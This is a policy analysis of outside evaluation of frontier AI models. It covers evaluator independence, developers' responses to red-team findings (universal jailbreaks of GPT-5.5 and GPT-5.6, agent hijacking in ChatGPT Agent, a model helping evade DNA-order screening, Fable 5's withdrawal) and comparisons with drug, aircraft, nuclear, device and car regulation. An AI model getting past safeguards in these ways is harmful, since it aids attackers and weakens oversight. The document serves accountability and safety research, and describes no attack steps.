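Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the financial criteria. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept gifts that employees of frontier developers give or direct. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. This independence is METR's best reply to the charge that evaluators work for the companies. It is a strong reply because experiments in other industries have found that who pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports.

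Operational dependence is harder to avoid. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free model access during its six days at OpenAI, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire level 1 audit. The credits don't pay salaries, and METR could hardly profit from them by favoring OpenAI. But OpenAI also had to raise METR's usage limits from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute between the first and third visits so that the team could get through the data. A less cooperative company could have kept to every term of the agreement and still left METR unable to finish.

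The most candid statement about evaluators' independence is a footnote in METR's August report. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents in future. These considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though METR said it stood by its substantive claims. It also accepted some of OpenAI's suggestions on structure, emphasis and tone.

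Goodwill of this kind may soften METR's reports, though it probably does not lead METR to publish claims it thinks are false. METR might choose a milder adjective, put a concern in a footnote instead of the summary, or decide not to press a question. Such effects are almost impossible to detect from outside. METR deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, since most evaluators under similar pressure have not been so open.

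METR's record with Anthropic gives some evidence against a stronger form of the worry, that developers will punish evaluators for adverse findings. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February report on 8 May. Three months later, Anthropic let METR's staff in for eleven weeks, and they then published another criticism. Anthropic has not punished METR for its findings, but this is one company's behaviour over half a year, and nothing obliges Anthropic to continue or its rivals to do the same.

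People also move between organisations in this field. Greenblatt took part in the August inquiry as a Redwood employee on contract to METR, and METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff. The two organisations named on the inquiry were therefore less independent of each other than they might appear. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders and partners, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. If METR and the institute both approve a model, their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

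Ties between evaluators and developers are not very surprising, because few people know how to test these systems and most of them have worked together or will. A ban on all ties would leave hardly anyone to evaluate the systems. The realistic safeguards are disclosure, a waiting period before people move between an evaluator and a developer, and more evaluators. The overlap also creates a risk for the companies, because each has to trust METR not to pass its secrets to a rival. METR staff were inside OpenAI on 15 and 16 August, a few days after colleagues had started work at Anthropic.

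### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who criticised OpenAI's embedded programme, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI's dismissal of three of its safety researchers in October 2026 therefore also matters for outside evaluation.

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three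 said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher might share something with an evaluator in good faith and still break a confidentiality rule. A company that hosts outsiders needs such rules, and METR works under strict ones. But whichever account was correct, an employee who read the news that week would have learned that contact with an evaluator could become part of a dispute over losing their job.

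OpenAI's November terms let some assessors speak freely only to pre-approved staff. Clear rules could protect employees who want to help, because those on the approved list have permission in advance. They also let the company choose whom the assessors hear from most easily. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for confirming things assessors learn informally. It would help to know how often assessors ask to speak to someone not on the list, and how often OpenAI agrees.

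## Tracing evaluators' findings to changes by the developer

In most cases only the developer can change a model or hold it back, so an evaluator with excellent access, months of time and no ties to the company can still fail to reduce any harm. To judge whether outside checks work, a reader has to find out what the developer did about individual findings.

### From finding to effect

Five steps lie between a finding and any reduction in harm. The evaluator reports the problem to the developer. The developer acknowledges it, ideally after reproducing it, and then fixes it by retraining the model, adding a filter or restricting who can use a feature. Someone, preferably the evaluator who found the problem, retests the fix on the version that customers will get. If the fix isn't ready or doesn't hold, the developer delays the release, limits it or cancels it.

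Ordinary software security often leaves a good record of the early steps. In June 2026, the security company Zenity told OpenAI about a flaw that let an attacker set up a hidden agent and send it instructions by email. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and fixed the flaw on 8 June, four days after Zenity disclosed it. People were already using the product, so this was not a pre-release check, but few findings about unreleased models are dated this precisely.

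Retesting is the easiest step to skip, and it matters more for AI models than for most software. A filter trained to block one attack may miss similar attacks or start blocking harmless requests, and later retraining can undo the fix. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document what it did and why, and send this to the verifier and the body that oversees the verifier. The verifier would then retest and look for related problems that the fix had introduced.

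### The Belfer Center's count of responses

The broadest attempt to trace evaluators' findings to developers' responses is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published through Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

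Some findings call for no response, such as a report that a model behaved well. The authors therefore kept only adverse findings that came from empirical tests, concerned a model or developer they could identify, and described a credible hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks. That left 211, or 19% of the total. Using the companies' frameworks was a shrewd choice because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard that its own policy lists. The authors then applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, which left 179.

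They counted a company's response only if it was specific and proportionate. The company had to have publicly documented a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found such a response for 25 of the 179 findings, a documented response rate of 14%, and none for the other 154.

The true response rate is at least this 14%. If developers also fixed half of the other 154 problems without documenting it, the rate would be (25 + 77) ÷ 179, or 57%, and if they fixed all of them, it would be 100%. The rate of successful fixes could still be below 14%, because a company can document a safeguard that doesn't work.

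Companies fix some problems privately, so the data can't show that developers ignored 86% of serious findings. Publicly describing the fix for a jailbreak can tell attackers where to look next. Contracts can also restrict disclosure. Under the terms OpenAI published in November 2025, an evaluator's own work product counts as OpenAI's confidential information.

Other fixes are public, but nobody can match them to specific findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company mitigated every finding from four private red-teaming organisations before launch, but the passage doesn't name the organisations or the individual findings. Under a rule that requires explicit attribution, that statement couldn't remove any of the 179 items from the list, even if it is true.

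Researchers often test models that are already on sale, and by the time they publish, the developer may have replaced the model. It may also have fixed the problem in the next model without mentioning the paper. Developers had had little time to respond to findings from August 2026 when the study came out in November.

The study covers only findings that evaluators published, which could make the record look better than it is. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a developer with an exit clause can keep adverse findings from the public, and those findings would be missing from the 179.

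The Belfer Center study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders usually can't confirm that a developer responded to evaluators' findings, which is close to the study's own conclusion. It is much weaker evidence about how often developers respond.

The paper also examines whether policymakers took up the 211 adverse findings. It documents some uptake for 40 (19%), but binding action in only one case. This result is less ambiguous than the 86% figure because laws and official orders are generally public, while a company's changes to a filter are not.

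### Fixes that developers made before release

Companies' own accounts show that some findings lead to fixes before release. The table gives six examples. "UK institute" means Britain's AI Security Institute, and "US centre" means its American counterpart, then called CAISI.

| Model and release | What outsiders found | What the developer did | Who confirmed the fix | Change to the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
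| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | US centre and UK institute got past the filters in several ways | Patched the filters and redesigned part of the safeguards | Anthropic; both institutes tested several versions | None reported |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | UK institute reported over a dozen flaws in biological safeguards | Fixed product settings and enforcement, retrained filters | UK institute, according to OpenAI | None reported |
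| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK institute found a universal jailbreak for hacking | Updated the safeguards several times | OpenAI, citing other outside testers; UK institute couldn't | None reported |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private teams found ways past the safeguards | Mitigated all of them | OpenAI | Limited preview, at the government's request |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round | Worked to mitigate those reported | OpenAI; UK institute expected more | Same preview |
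| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio found that the model rarely refused to help evade DNA-order screening | Supplied an updated model | SecureBio | None reported |

A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It is the most valuable kind for an attacker, and most of these tests were meant to find one.

#### Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

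*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes Anthropic's most fundamental fix, a response to a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's filters didn't recognise them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than patching only that attack. The company says government testers found flaws both before and after deployment, but for most of them it doesn't say when, so a reader can't tell how many of the fixes were in place at release.

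OpenAI's work with the UK institute in 2025 was unusually continuous. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it began in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. Some of the flaws the institute found were in the product's settings and let malicious material in or out without triggering moderation.

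The institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off so many moderation flags while doing so that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. This is useful confirmation because it comes from the people who found the flaws, although OpenAI is the one reporting it.

VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks in a separate round of private testing of ChatGPT Agent. It said that 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds and that OpenAI deployed fixes before launch.

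Even so, ChatGPT Agent was released with two serious vulnerabilities. The US centre had early access to the product but found the flaws only when it later tested the released version. An attacker could have used them to take over the computer systems an agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The centre's staff first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, but then they combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but customers had already been using the product.

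#### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a missing retest. The UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reported that the institute tried to test the final version but couldn't verify it because of a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model without that verification.

OpenAI said its other outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim replied that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, though he conceded that the fix might well be good and that account bans and monitoring added protection. His complaint is still fair, because the institute had beaten the earlier version in six hours and was the obvious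 body to check the new one. A configuration problem also sounds like something a short delay could have solved.

OpenAI started outside testing of GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June and made the model generally available on 9 July. In the system card, OpenAI says it mitigated all the private teams' findings. It says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the UK institute's jailbreaks, and that the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round up to then, often within hours.

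OpenAI was more exact about a jailbreak that its own automated search had found. At first, the attack worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and after further work it worked on 0%. OpenAI gave no before-and-after figures for the jailbreaks that outsiders reported, so readers can't tell how well its fixes for them worked.

During the 2025 work on GPT-5's biological safeguards, new attacks got harder to find, which suggests that the fixes addressed more than the attacks the testers had reported. In its account of the 2026 work on GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards, OpenAI doesn't report that attacks got harder for the institute to find. This matters because fixing 20 jailbreaks doesn't make an attacker's job much harder if finding another takes only a few more hours.

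#### GPT-6.2 Astra and gpt-oss

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra comes closest to a complete public record of an evaluator's findings leading to a change by the developer. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings, received an updated model before the release, and published its DNA-screening results for both versions. This doesn't prove that OpenAI made the change because of SecureBio, since OpenAI may have already planned the update.

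Outside reviewers can also change how a developer tests a model. Reviewers examined OpenAI's experiments on its downloadable gpt-oss models, and their recommendations led OpenAI to change the final retraining process it used to look for dangerous abilities. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. Publishing the rejections takes little effort and lets outsiders challenge them.

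### Releases that an outside finding changed

In their accounts of the launches in the table, the companies don't attribute any change of date to an outside finding. The closest case is GPT-5.6, which had a limited preview, but the government had asked for that limit. OpenAI wrote that testing was continuing during the preview and did not attribute the limit to an outside finding.

The absence of reported delays is hard to interpret. Developers seldom announce release dates far ahead, so a company could postpone a launch by two weeks to fix a flaw without anyone outside noticing. The flaws may also have been quick to fix. A more worrying possibility is that developers set the date first and fit the fixes around it. The release of GPT-5.5 without the institute's retest seems to fit this explanation better.

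The best-documented change came after a model's release. Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to the government order of 12 June 2026, and Anthropic kept the model offline for 19 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company used the time to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic says the US centre tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

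Fable 5 went through all five steps, but withdrawing it may have prevented very little harm. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models. The government treated the problem as much more serious. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis the think tank CNAS wrote while the model was still offline, called the severity contested. The US centre's reported praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the government, because the centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

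CNAS also notes a finding that attracted far less attention, which Anthropic had reported in Fable 5's model card. The UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic may have dealt with this before launch, but there is no sign that the finding delayed the release. Amazon's finding, by contrast, led to the model's withdrawal from the market three days after launch. Amazon had gone to senior officials, which suggests that who is told about a finding can matter as much as how serious it is.

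An agreed severity scale might make this less arbitrary. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The level depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort an attack needs, and how easy the technique is to discover. Assessors can raise the resulting level but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Going by Anthropic's account, the jailbreak Amazon reported would score about 0.

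It also matters who scores each jailbreak on the scale. CNAS proposes that the US centre and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it on models from several companies, and then judge the risk. That seems better than leaving the scoring to the developer, which has an interest in a low score, or to a competitor that reported the flaw.

### A record for one finding

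Evaluators and developers already have most of the information a reader needs to follow a finding through all five steps. They could publish it as a short record without revealing the attack.

Suppose that Halden, the invented developer from earlier, had asked its evaluator to attack the filters as well as measure the model's knowledge, and had still planned its release for 1 June.

| Step | Entry | How a reader could confirm it |
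|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The safeguards keep a novice from getting serious help with a biological weapon | Halden's system card makes the same claim |
| Finding | One technique got past the filters on 34 of 40 test requests; version of 4 May | The evaluator publishes the result, without the technique |
| Severity | Evaluator: 3 out of 4. Halden: 2 out of 4 | Both publish their reasons |
| Reported | 14 May | The evaluator publishes the date |
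| Acknowledged | 15 May, after Halden reproduced it | Halden publishes the date |
| Fixed | 21 May, with a retrained filter | The system card describes the fix and credits the evaluator |
| First retest | 23 May: reported technique 0 of 40, close variants 9 of 40 | The evaluator publishes both figures |
| Retest of the release version | 3 June: reported technique 0 of 40, close variants 1 of 40 | The evaluator names the version, and Halden confirms that customers get it |
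| Release | Moved from 1 June to 5 June | Halden told the evaluator the planned date in writing on 4 May |
| Still open | The evaluator expects that other techniques would work | The evaluator writes this entry, and Halden can't edit it |

The second retest covers the late changes Halden made on 27 May. Retesting close variants also matters, because on 23 May the fix looked perfect against the reported technique, but nearly a quarter of the requests still got through when the evaluator changed the attack slightly.

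Reporting the numbers also shows how limited the conclusion is, which "Halden fixed the problem" would hide. Zero successes in 40 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, which wouldn't stop someone who could repeat the attack all day.

Companies would probably resist the planned release date more than any other entry, because it reveals when a finding has delayed a product. Without that date, though, there is no way to find out whether findings ever delay products. Halden could keep the date private until after the release, as long as the evaluator had it from the start.

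The public version should omit the technique itself. Under the scheme in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the company and the oversight body would get the full report, including the confidential parts. An official could then check the public record against it.

A record like this for GPT-5.5 would have shown a finding, a fix, an unsuccessful attempt to retest, and no reported change to the release. The incomplete retest wouldn't have meant that the fix was bad, but a customer or regulator would have seen it on launch day and could have asked OpenAI when the institute would be able to complete it.

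## Comparing AI with drugs, aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and cars

OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 before Britain's AI Security Institute had confirmed the fix, because no law required that confirmation first. An American drug company could not have done the same. Older industries differ in who must show that a product is safe and who may refuse to approve it. The table compares AI with the American systems for drugs, airliners, nuclear reactors and cars, and with the European Union's system for medical devices, in which private firms issue the certificates.

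| Regime | Who must prove what | Who does the tests | Who pays | Who can refuse | Typical time and cost | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, US | The company: benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | The company | The company, including a $4.6 million application fee | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 7 to 8 years from the start of human trials; median $708 million to develop a drug | Further trials, safety reports, withdrawal |
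| Airliners, US | The manufacturer: the design meets agreed standards | The manufacturer, with the regulator joining some tests | The manufacturer; taxpayers fund the regulator | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 5 to 9 years for a new type; perhaps $100 million or more | Defect reports, compulsory repairs, grounding |
| Reactors, US | The applicant: the plant will be safe to build and run | The applicant and its suppliers | The applicant, including hourly review fees | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 4 years of review in past cases; over $500 million to prepare one design | Inspectors based on site, shutdown orders |
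| High-risk medical devices, EU | The manufacturer: the device meets EU requirements | The manufacturer; a private certifier reviews the evidence | The manufacturer, which picks the certifier | The certifier | Often over a year; fees vary widely | Yearly audits, some surprise visits, incident reports |
| Cars, US | The manufacturer: each car meets federal standards | The manufacturer | The manufacturer; taxpayers fund spot checks | Nobody before sale | No wait or fee for approval | Spot checks, defect reports, recalls |
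| Frontier AI, December 2026 | No general duty to prove a model safe to someone who can refuse it | The developer and any outsiders it invites | The developer, donors or taxpayers | The developer; governments have stepped in only ad hoc or can act later | Outside tests often take days or weeks; a basic audit might cost $300,000–600,000 | The developer's own monitoring, some incident reports, outside teams inside two companies |

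In all six rows, the maker does most of the testing. An outside evaluator who runs new tests on an unreleased AI model does something drug reviewers seldom do. However, AI developers mostly have no duty to convince anyone else that a model is safe before releasing it.

### Drugs and aircraft

A company with a new drug tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then on people, and sends the results to the FDA. The agency's doctors, statisticians and chemists decide whether the benefits outweigh the known risks for the intended patients. FDA's *Development & Approval Process* explains that they do not test the drug themselves. The agency long expected two good trials. In February 2026, its commissioner and a deputy announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one would normally be enough (Prasad and Makary, 2026).

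The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, but the trials take much longer. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) reports a median of 8.3 years from the application to start human testing to approval, or 7.0 years for drugs in an expedited programme. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. Both figures include failed drugs and the cost of capital, so they cover inventing a drug as well as proving that it works. Comparing them with the price of an AI audit would therefore be unfair.

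The FDA does use its power to refuse applications. It approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in fiscal year 2024 in the first round of review, according to preliminary figures in its *Performance Report to Congress*. A company that fails can fix the problems and apply again. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for AI, because companies don't attribute any postponement to an outside finding in their accounts of their launches.

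The FDA's fee for a drug application is $4,600,753 in the 2027 fiscal year (*Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*). Four such fees would exceed the annual budget of the American AI testing centre, which is $15 million by the higher of two published figures (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*). Drug companies pay the fee to a public agency, so they can't shop around for a more lenient reviewer.

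The FDA can require further trials after it approves a drug. It sometimes approves a drug for a serious disease based on early signs of benefit, such as a change in a laboratory measurement, on condition that the company then runs trials to confirm the benefit. If those trials don't confirm it, the agency may withdraw the approval.

An aircraft manufacturer and the FAA first agree on the "certification basis", the set of rules the design must meet. The manufacturer then writes a plan for each rule, saying which test, analysis or inspection will show compliance, and the FAA reviews the plans before the main tests begin. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases, which end with one certificate for the design and another for the factory. A new type usually takes five to nine years to certify, and a modified version of an approved one takes three to five.

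The cost of certification is harder to find. Siemens, which sells engineering software to manufacturers, puts it at more than $100 million for a commercial aircraft, but a vendor's estimate is weak evidence. In 1992 the GAO, the investigative office of Congress, reported that the FAA did not charge manufacturers for certification, though several European authorities did.

### Reactors, medical devices and cars

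A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a detailed safety analysis. The commission's staff question the company for years and bill it roughly $300 an hour. A separate committee of experts reviews the application, and the commission holds a hearing before it allows construction. The commission received the application for Georgia's two Vogtle reactors in 2008 and granted the licences in 2012. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, says it spent over $500 million preparing the application for its first design, and the commission's technical review then took about three and a half years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to write rules that would limit reviews of new reactors to 18 months.

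A combined licence to build and operate a reactor lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, with the acceptable results. The commission must confirm that the plant has passed before the operator loads fuel. As with aircraft, the two sides agree on the criteria first, which makes it much harder to argue afterwards that a bad result was good enough.

The monitoring that follows is the closest precedent for the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission bases inspectors at every operating plant and reassigns them after some years so that they don't get too close to the staff. The operator must give them office space and free access to the site, and its employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI has much less freedom than these inspectors.

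EU rules for medical devices depend on the risk. The maker of a simple bandage can declare for itself that the product complies, but the maker of anything riskier, such as a heart valve, must hire a notified body, a private certifier that a national authority has approved and supervises. The notified body reviews the design file, the clinical evidence and the factory's quality system. Its certificate lets the manufacturer put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the EU. Under the 2017 regulation, a certificate lasts up to five years, with yearly audits and at least one unannounced visit during that period. The manufacturer remains legally responsible for the device.

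The White House accord on AI has a weakness similar to this system's, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord also lacks this system's main strength, because a company that fails its audit can still release the product.

American manufacturers have certified their own cars since 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration approves nothing in advance, but it buys cars from dealers and tests some of them. Sexton is therefore wrong to write that the United States vets cars, along with medicines and nuclear technology, before they reach the public. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and repair the cars for free, and fines for serious violations can exceed $100 million.

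AI regulation in California resembles car regulation more than drug approval, because the company makes a statement and the state can punish it later. But the law on cars requires objective standards. A regulator can crash a car at a set speed and measure whether the forces on a dummy's head stayed below a fixed limit. California lets each AI developer write its own safety framework, so there is no common limit to test a model against.

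### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed certification

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, when it was under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), so Boeing asked to amend an existing certificate. The FAA approved the amendment in March 2017.

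The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The failure then developed in five steps:

1. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten, which Boeing recorded as a catastrophic outcome.
2. Boeing nevertheless rated such a malfunction below the most serious category, and this allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.
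3. In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA test pilots knew about the change but key certification engineers did not, and that Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents detailing it.
4. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.
5. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. The FAA estimated that December that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on one. An Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people in March 2019, and regulators grounded the MAX.

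The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues cite figures suggesting that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees acting for the FAA perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The House committee that investigated the disaster listed this "conflicted representation" among five causes, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over its regulator (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)). The committee's Republicans called the report partisan.

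The FAA says it has "never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft", and points out that its own experts tested MCAS in flight. Legally the FAA is right, because the company employees involved act under its authority, but the distinction mattered less in practice. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022) found that the agency's final review covered the completeness of a manufacturer's paperwork and the high-risk findings, but did not usually include an independent check of the technical basis for those findings.

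Delegation can't be the whole explanation, though, because European manufacturers make all such findings themselves. The GAO reported that European officials then examine the technical basis of the findings and look more closely at the riskier ones. The GAO could not say whether either system produced safer aircraft, and the European regulator had also accepted the MAX.

The warning sign in AI verification is an outside reviewer who accepts the developer's conclusion without reworking the reasoning, particularly after a late change. Google's arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Pro partly fits this description, because the company drew the conclusions itself. A developer may also avoid a full check by describing a new model as a variant of an old one. Europe's code of practice leaves room for this with its exception for similarly safe models.

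Besides limiting delegation, the reforms after the crashes protected manufacturers' employees who act for the FAA. Since September 2022, manufacturers have had to investigate any claim that managers interfered with these employees, and report the result to the agency. The employees can also speak freely to FAA officials at any time. Staff at AI companies have no protection as clear, and OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed was partly about contact with METR. Europe's aviation regulator bars its engineers from verifying designs that they worked on as a manufacturer's employee, according to Aviation Today's *New Report Compares EASA, FAA Approaches to Certifying New Commercial Airplanes* (2022). AI evaluators could copy this conflict-of-interest rule at little cost.

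### How PIP kept its certificate

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to about 300,000 women worldwide. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm. TÜV reviewed the factory's quality system and the design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. PIP then filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed from industrial silicone.

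TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV announced every visit in advance and never examined the business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived and showed them false documents. The purchase records might have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

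People outside the certification system discovered the problem. French surgeons noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. Inspectors from the national regulator found the unapproved silicone at the factory in March 2010, and the authorities took the implants off the market. PIP's founder later went to prison for fraud.

TÜV said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. The Court of Justice held that the rules at the time did not generally require a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. An auditor could apparently follow the inspection rules for a decade and miss what was in the product. The 2017 regulation therefore required notified bodies to make surprise visits and test samples.

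PIP's case suggests a different warning sign from Boeing's. In AI, the equivalent would be an evaluator that sees only what the developer chooses to show, on dates the developer knows in advance, and never checks what customers receive. METR had to accept OpenAI's word that the transcripts it read in August were unredacted. METR saw no sign of deception, but TÜV saw none at PIP either.

An AI evaluator can check more easily than a device auditor whether the released product matches the one it tested. It can open an ordinary customer account under another name, repeat some of its tests and compare the results. This is roughly what the American car regulator does when it buys from a dealer, but it costs much less. It wouldn't expose anything hidden inside the company. For that, an evaluator needs records that nobody prepared for the audit, such as logs of computing use, which are an AI company's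 closest equivalent to PIP's invoices.

### Which regimes followed disasters

In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year with a law requiring evidence of safety before a drug could be sold. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that drugs work.

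Car regulation followed years of road deaths more than any single disaster. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads when Congress acted in 1966. In 2000, Congress also required manufacturers to send the regulator early warnings of possible defects, after failures of Firestone tyres that investigators linked to more than 200 deaths. Europe's medical device rules began in the 1990s largely to let manufacturers sell across borders, and the PIP breast implant scandal was one of the main reasons for tightening them.

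The other two regimes came before their worst accidents. The aircraft industry wanted federal certification in 1926 because passengers were afraid to fly. Congress wrote the licensing system for civilian reactors in 1954, before the country had a commercial nuclear plant. It could do so partly because the government already controlled the technology. Both systems became stricter after disasters, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

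So regulation can come before a serious incident, at least when the industry needs public trust or the state already has control. AI companies have some need for public trust. But their September 2026 pledges to admit evaluators came after the attack on Hugging Face, which fits the more common pattern of acting after an incident.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Older industries have ways to deal with change, though critics of these comparisons usually object that an aircraft design stays fixed for years while an AI product can change every week. By January 2022 the FAA had approved over 75,000 certificates for modifications to existing aircraft, according to the GAO. In the 2024 fiscal year the FDA received 3,207 requests to change how companies manufacture approved drugs. Of these, 1,411 were for changes that needed FDA approval first, and 1,796 were for smaller changes that did not.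 AI developers and evaluators could similarly agree in advance which changes call for a new test.

The speed of AI releases is a more serious obstacle. The FDA aims to review a manufacturing change that needs prior approval within four months. OpenAI documented seven models or updates in eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. A review on the FDA's timetable would often finish after the developer had replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that they lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. That seems sensible, although it would leave many models without a valid audit for much of their time on the market.

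A general-purpose model also has no stated use. The FDA approves a drug for particular patients with a particular condition, and will accept greater risks if those patients would otherwise die. With AI, the hacking skill that helps a company find holes in its own network also helps a criminal find them. An evaluator can't weigh the benefits against the risks without some idea of who will use the model, and the developer may not know.

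An AI model can be easier or harder to recall than products in other industries, depending on how it was released. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for every customer on the day the government told it to, whereas a car recall takes months and never reaches every car. But once a model's weights are public, no recall is possible, because the developer can't control the copies that people have downloaded.

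The lack of agreed safety thresholds is probably the deepest difference between AI and these industries. In aviation, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't show this, because reasonable confidence would require around three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead combine decades of data on component failure rates with designs in which several components must fail at once to destroy the aircraft. The 737 MAX shows how badly this can go wrong when one of the assumptions is false, but reviewers can at least check the calculation.

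AI evaluators have nothing comparable. They don't know a language model's "components" in this sense, and the same trick may defeat two safeguards that look independent. Even if Halden's evaluator, in the earlier invented example, had retested the reported attack a million times instead of 40, it would have learned nothing about attacks nobody had thought of. Nor is there agreement on what rate would be acceptable.

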